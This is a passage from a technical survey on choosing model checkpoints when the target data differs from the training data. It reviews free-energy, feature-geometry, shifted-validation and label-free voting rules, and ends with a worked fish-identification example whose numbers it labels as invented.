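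Zaveri designed the rule on two benchmarks and fixed it before looking at two others, camera-trap photographs and images of car interiors. Across their 14 target domains, it did better than plain source validation on five and worse on nine. Its average advantage, with the two benchmarks weighted equally, was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. Some individual effects were large in both directions, including a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location and a loss of 4.3 on one car model. The extra work did not produce a reliable improvement, though the interval is too wide to rule out a small one.

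Source validation can still choose a checkpoint that transfers considerably worse than another from the same run. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared the source-validated and oracle checkpoints from each 10,000-step run. When the networks combined three techniques for handling shift, the source-validated checkpoint achieved about 53% of the oracle checkpoint's gain in one type of test and 26% in another. One network scored 1.03 points below ordinary training with the source-validated checkpoint and 2.80 points above it with the oracle checkpoint. The winner's curse inflates the oracle's scores, so the true losses from source validation are somewhat smaller.

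### Free energy around a checkpoint

Without several domains or any target images, a rule has to work from the source data and the weights. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, start from the idea that a checkpoint is easy to adapt if many sets of weights close to it already do well on the target. They measure this with the free energy

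$$F_T(w^*) = -\ln \int_{\text{near } w^*} e^{-m K_T(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

Here $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $K_T(w)$ is the target loss of a network with weights $w$ (measured from the lowest possible value), $m$ is the number of target images and $\varphi$ is a fixed weighting of the possible weights. With $m = 100$, weights with a loss of 0.01 count for $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and weights with a loss of 0.1 for only 0.00005. The integral therefore measures how much of the neighbourhood consists of good weights, and a lower free energy is better. For large $m$,

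$$F_T(w^*) \approx m\,K_T + \lambda_T \ln m ,$$

where $K_T$ is now the lowest target loss near the checkpoint. The number $\lambda_T$, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. It is low when the loss stays low over a wide region around the checkpoint.

Computing this takes target data, so Munn and Wei replace it with a quantity from the source. They choose the checkpoint with the lowest value of

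$$M\,m\,K_S(w^*) + \lambda_S \ln m ,$$

where $K_S$ and $\lambda_S$ are the source loss and the complexity measured on source data. They prove that this quantity, apart from a constant that is the same for every checkpoint, is an upper bound on the target free energy, under three conditions:

1. The checkpoint is at a local minimum of the source test loss.
2. Its complexity on the target is no higher than on the source.
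3. No example is more than $M$ times as likely in the target data as in the source data, for some finite $M$.

If the source has 100 equally common classes and the target has ten of them, also equally common, $M$ is 10. If the target contains anything the source lacks, $M$ is infinite and the bound is useless. Munn and Wei give the example of a source with only horses and a target with only cars.

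The criterion can select a checkpoint with a worse source loss. Suppose checkpoint A has a source loss 0.05 lower than checkpoint B, but its complexity is 20 higher. With $M = 2$, the criterion selects B if there are fewer than about 1,450 target images, and A if there are more. With $M = 10$, the threshold falls to about 215. The criterion therefore relies more on source loss as the target gets further from the source. Deng's digit results suggest it should rely on source loss less, since the longest-trained checkpoint gave the worst frozen features on a target very unlike the source. The bound doesn't guarantee a good choice here, because it becomes looser as $M$ grows, and the checkpoint with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest target loss.

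In practice $M$ is unknown, so Munn and Wei compare checkpoints with about the same source loss, where only complexity matters. They estimate the free energy by sampling:

1. Start at the checkpoint and hold its classification layer fixed.
2. Move the other weights in many small steps that follow the gradient of the source training loss, with added random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint.
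3. Average the training loss over the steps and multiply by the number of source images.

The average stays low if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, so the estimate, like the Fisher trace, favours checkpoints that are insensitive to such changes.

They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on 64 of CIFAR-100's classes with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values (momentum carries part of each training step over into the next). They then fine-tuned each final checkpoint for 100 steps on 20 other classes, mostly training a new classifier and changing the body only slightly. They also averaged results over 100 small tasks, each with five classes and five images per class. The table gives each measure's correlation with target accuracy. Lower is better for every measure, so a good one has a correlation near −1.

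| Measure on the source data | All 20 classes | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity (how sharply features change with the input) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Free energy was the best of the three, especially with few labels. The training loss didn't help, because it often fell to nearly the same value whatever the settings. But the table leaves out source validation accuracy, the rule that free energy would have to beat. The correlations also compare the ends of separate runs, so they don't show that free energy can be used to pick the best epoch of one run. The results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them, because the 20 target classes were absent from the source, which makes $M$ infinite by Munn and Wei's own example. Munn and Wei add that the sampling is still impractical for very large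 models.

### A score from the shape of the features

*TopoGeoScore* also uses only source data, but it examines the features instead of the weights. For each checkpoint, Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen took the features of 100 labelled validation images per class. They linked two images of the same class if each was among the other's ten nearest neighbours, which gives one graph per class. From the graphs they computed three quantities:

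- Global complexity is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links. It rises with the number of redundant links. Three images in a triangle score 0.81, and three in a chain score 0.69.
- Curvature measures whether neighbouring images share most of their own neighbours.
- A topological score counts loops and disconnected pieces.

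The final score is a weighted sum of these and the disagreement between the first two, and lower is better. The method learns the weights without target data by training the score to stay the same when the features are rotated or slightly disturbed, and to get worse when the class labels are shuffled.

The main test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 21 checkpoints saved ten epochs apart. The targets were CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10 images corrupted at five strengths.

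| Target | Rank correlation with accuracy | Selected checkpoint (%) | Oracle (%) | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | −0.95 | 89.75 | 89.75 | 0 |
| Corruption, strength 1 | −0.96 | 92.54 | 92.54 | 0 |
| Corruption, strength 2 | −0.94 | 88.44 | 88.45 | 0.004 |
| Corruption, strength 3 | −0.94 | 83.95 | 84.08 | 0.14 |
| Corruption, strength 4 | −0.93 | 79.97 | 80.18 | 0.20 |
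| Corruption, strength 5 | −0.86 | 70.55 | 70.97 | 0.42 |

The gaps are tiny, but the comparison leaves out source validation and the last checkpoint, and the last checkpoint may have done just as well. On CIFAR-10.1, the oracle scores 89.75% and the curvature-only rule scores 71.25%. These are exactly the scores of the last checkpoint and the geometric rule's pick, respectively, in the CIFAR run from *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. If the two papers used the same run, keeping the last checkpoint would also have had no gap on CIFAR-10.1.

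Accuracy and most measures of the features change steadily with the epoch, so a high rank correlation between them is easy to get along a training run. The researchers confirm this on a network of research papers, where the target papers come from later years. One topological measure had a rank correlation of 0.96 with target accuracy, but this fell to −0.29 after they adjusted for epoch and source validation accuracy. They did not report this adjustment for the ResNet-18.

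One ablation result in the paper also looks like an artefact. The reported gap to the oracle rises from 0 to 22 points when the selection score is no longer required to stay stable. But the checkpoint selected this way gets 70.55%, exactly what the usual selection gets at the strongest corruption, while the oracle's result comes from the weakest. The selection score uses no target images, so it is the same at all five corruption strengths. The 22-point gap is probably the difference between one checkpoint's results at the strongest and weakest corruption.

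### A small validation set with the wrong shift

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few labelled images from outside the source distribution are a better guide to choosing a checkpoint than any score computed on the source. The networks had to recognise new combinations of familiar properties. For example, a network that has seen yellow apples and green bananas must recognise a green apple. Using the records of more than 3,600 training runs, the study chose checkpoints in three ways and compared their test accuracy with the best the network reached at any time in training.

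Source validation on 10% of the training images fell 9.26 points short of the oracle on average, and validation on one held-out combination fell 9.97 points short. A mix of the two, weighted mostly toward source validation, was also 0.71 points worse than source validation alone. The winner's curse accounts for part of the shortfall but is unlikely to explain all nine points.

A single held-out combination is a poor sample of all the unseen ones. On a dataset of cars, a ResNet-18 scored 95.9% on source validation, 68.5% on the held-out combination and 52.3% on the test combinations. Source validation scores can also reach their maximum, after which they can't distinguish between late checkpoints. On a dataset of simple shapes, several networks reached 100% on source validation and 0% on the test. A shifted validation set is therefore useful when its shift matches the one the network will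 face, which usually means taking it from the target data.

### A checkpoint from the middle of a run

If the target score peaks at epoch 200 of a 300-epoch run, the next run should not necessarily last 200 epochs, because a mid-run checkpoint has not finished its learning-rate schedule. The table gives scores from the language-model comparison in *EvoLM*, where the mid-run checkpoints come from a 160-billion-token run. Every model had the same short instruction tuning before the maths tests.

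| Model | General language tasks (%) | Easiest maths problems (%) | Next level of maths problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, mid-run checkpoint | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, mid-run checkpoint | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

The maths columns show the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was right. The checkpoints and full runs differ by less than 0.4 points on the general tasks, but the full runs score 2.5 to 8.6 points higher on maths. The checkpoints' maths scores are also lower at 40 billion tokens of pre-training than at 20 billion. This misleadingly suggests that longer pre-training hurts, but the full runs score about the same at both lengths.

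For an image network, a team can test how much the unfinished learning-rate schedule matters by continuing training from a copy of the chosen checkpoint while lowering the rate to zero, as Zhai and colleagues did.

### Picking and scoring on the same examples

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much of a checkpoint's apparent advantage remains on new examples, using 75 fine-tuning runs of language models with at least ten checkpoints each. They split the test questions into random halves, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint's accuracy was 1.33 points higher than the last checkpoint's on the half used for choosing, but only 0.05 points higher on the other half.

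So nearly all of the apparent gain was noise, even though the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 points. The selection gaps of about one point in earlier sections need the same caution.

Choosing a checkpoint with separate validation questions did little better. In 60 runs on maths problems, choosing by accuracy on about 310 labelled questions gained 0.01 points over the last checkpoint (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Using 310 questions instead of 32 improved the result by 0.32 points. Choosing by validation loss did 0.70 points worse than using the last checkpoint.

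Chang and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no labels. For each question it finds the most common answer among all the checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. The chosen checkpoint scored 0.15 points above the last one, with an interval that includes zero. The rule would be easy to use on unlabelled target images, but it could fail where a shift matters most, when target accuracy peaks early and then declines. Most of the saved checkpoints would then come from after the peak, and the vote would favour them.

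### A worked selection

Suppose the team with the underwater camera trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with labels for 300 epochs and saved a checkpoint every five epochs, sixty in all. It wants to use frozen features to tell 12 kinds of reef fish apart. It has collected 1,800 photographs, and a biologist has time to label 600 of them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The team keeps all sixty checkpoints and the ImageNet validation score of each. It also saves the optimiser's state at a few of them, so that it can resume training from those points with a falling learning rate. It writes down its default choice before looking at any fish data. Epoch 290 has the best ImageNet validation score.

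**Comparing a few checkpoints.** If the team tested all sixty checkpoints on a small sample, the best score would mostly reflect luck. It instead tests six that are far apart or are obvious defaults, and could add one proposed by Neural Coherence. The biologist labels 300 photographs, and the team trains a new classifier on each checkpoint's features, choosing the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. The photographs rotate between training and testing so that each is used for testing once. Photographs from the same dive stay in the same group because they share light and water.

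| Checkpoint | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Fish identified, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 100 | 72.4 | 201 |
| Epoch 150 | 75.9 | 219 |
| Epoch 200 | 78.3 | 228 |
| Epoch 250 | 80.2 | 222 |
| Epoch 290 (source validation) | 81.3 | 213 |
| Epoch 300 (last) | 81.2 | 214 |

Epoch 200 leads epoch 290 by 15 photographs, or 5.0 points. If only epoch 200 is right on 33 photographs and only epoch 290 is right on 18, the standard error of the lead is 2.4 points. The neighbouring checkpoints also beat epoch 290, which makes a real peak more likely than a lucky score. But epoch 200 is the best of six checkpoints, so its measured lead is probably larger than its true lead.

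**Confirm on new photographs.** The team now compares only epochs 200 and 290, on the other 1,500 photographs, which come from different dives. Photographs that get the same answer from both classifiers cannot affect the difference in accuracy, so the biologist labels only the 270 on which they disagree. Epoch 200 is right on 126 of these, epoch 290 on 84 and neither on 60. Epoch 200 therefore leads by 42 photographs out of 1,500, or 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.0. Labelling 270 photographs chosen at random would have given a standard error of 2.3. The team uses epoch 200 and reports a gain of 2.8 points instead of 5.0.

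**The test should match how the network will be used.** If the team later fine-tunes on its 570 labelled photographs, it should do so once from epoch 200 and once from epoch 290, then compare the results. Fine-tuning usually shrinks the gap between checkpoints and can reverse their ranking.

The team could have kept epoch 290 and skipped the fish comparison if its new images had been ordinary photographs of ImageNet's own classes, where accuracy tends to follow source accuracy closely. It could also have done so if it had thousands of labelled natural photographs for fine-tuning, because late checkpoints then do nearly as well as the best one. With only 50 labels, the standard error would have been nearly 6 points, so the team would have had no better option than source validation.

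It would not have been sensible for a network pre-trained without labels and meant for segmentation, because the pretext loss can keep improving while the patch features become useless. For such a network, the team should label the pixels of some images and score a few widely spaced checkpoints on them, or at least check for collapse with DSE.
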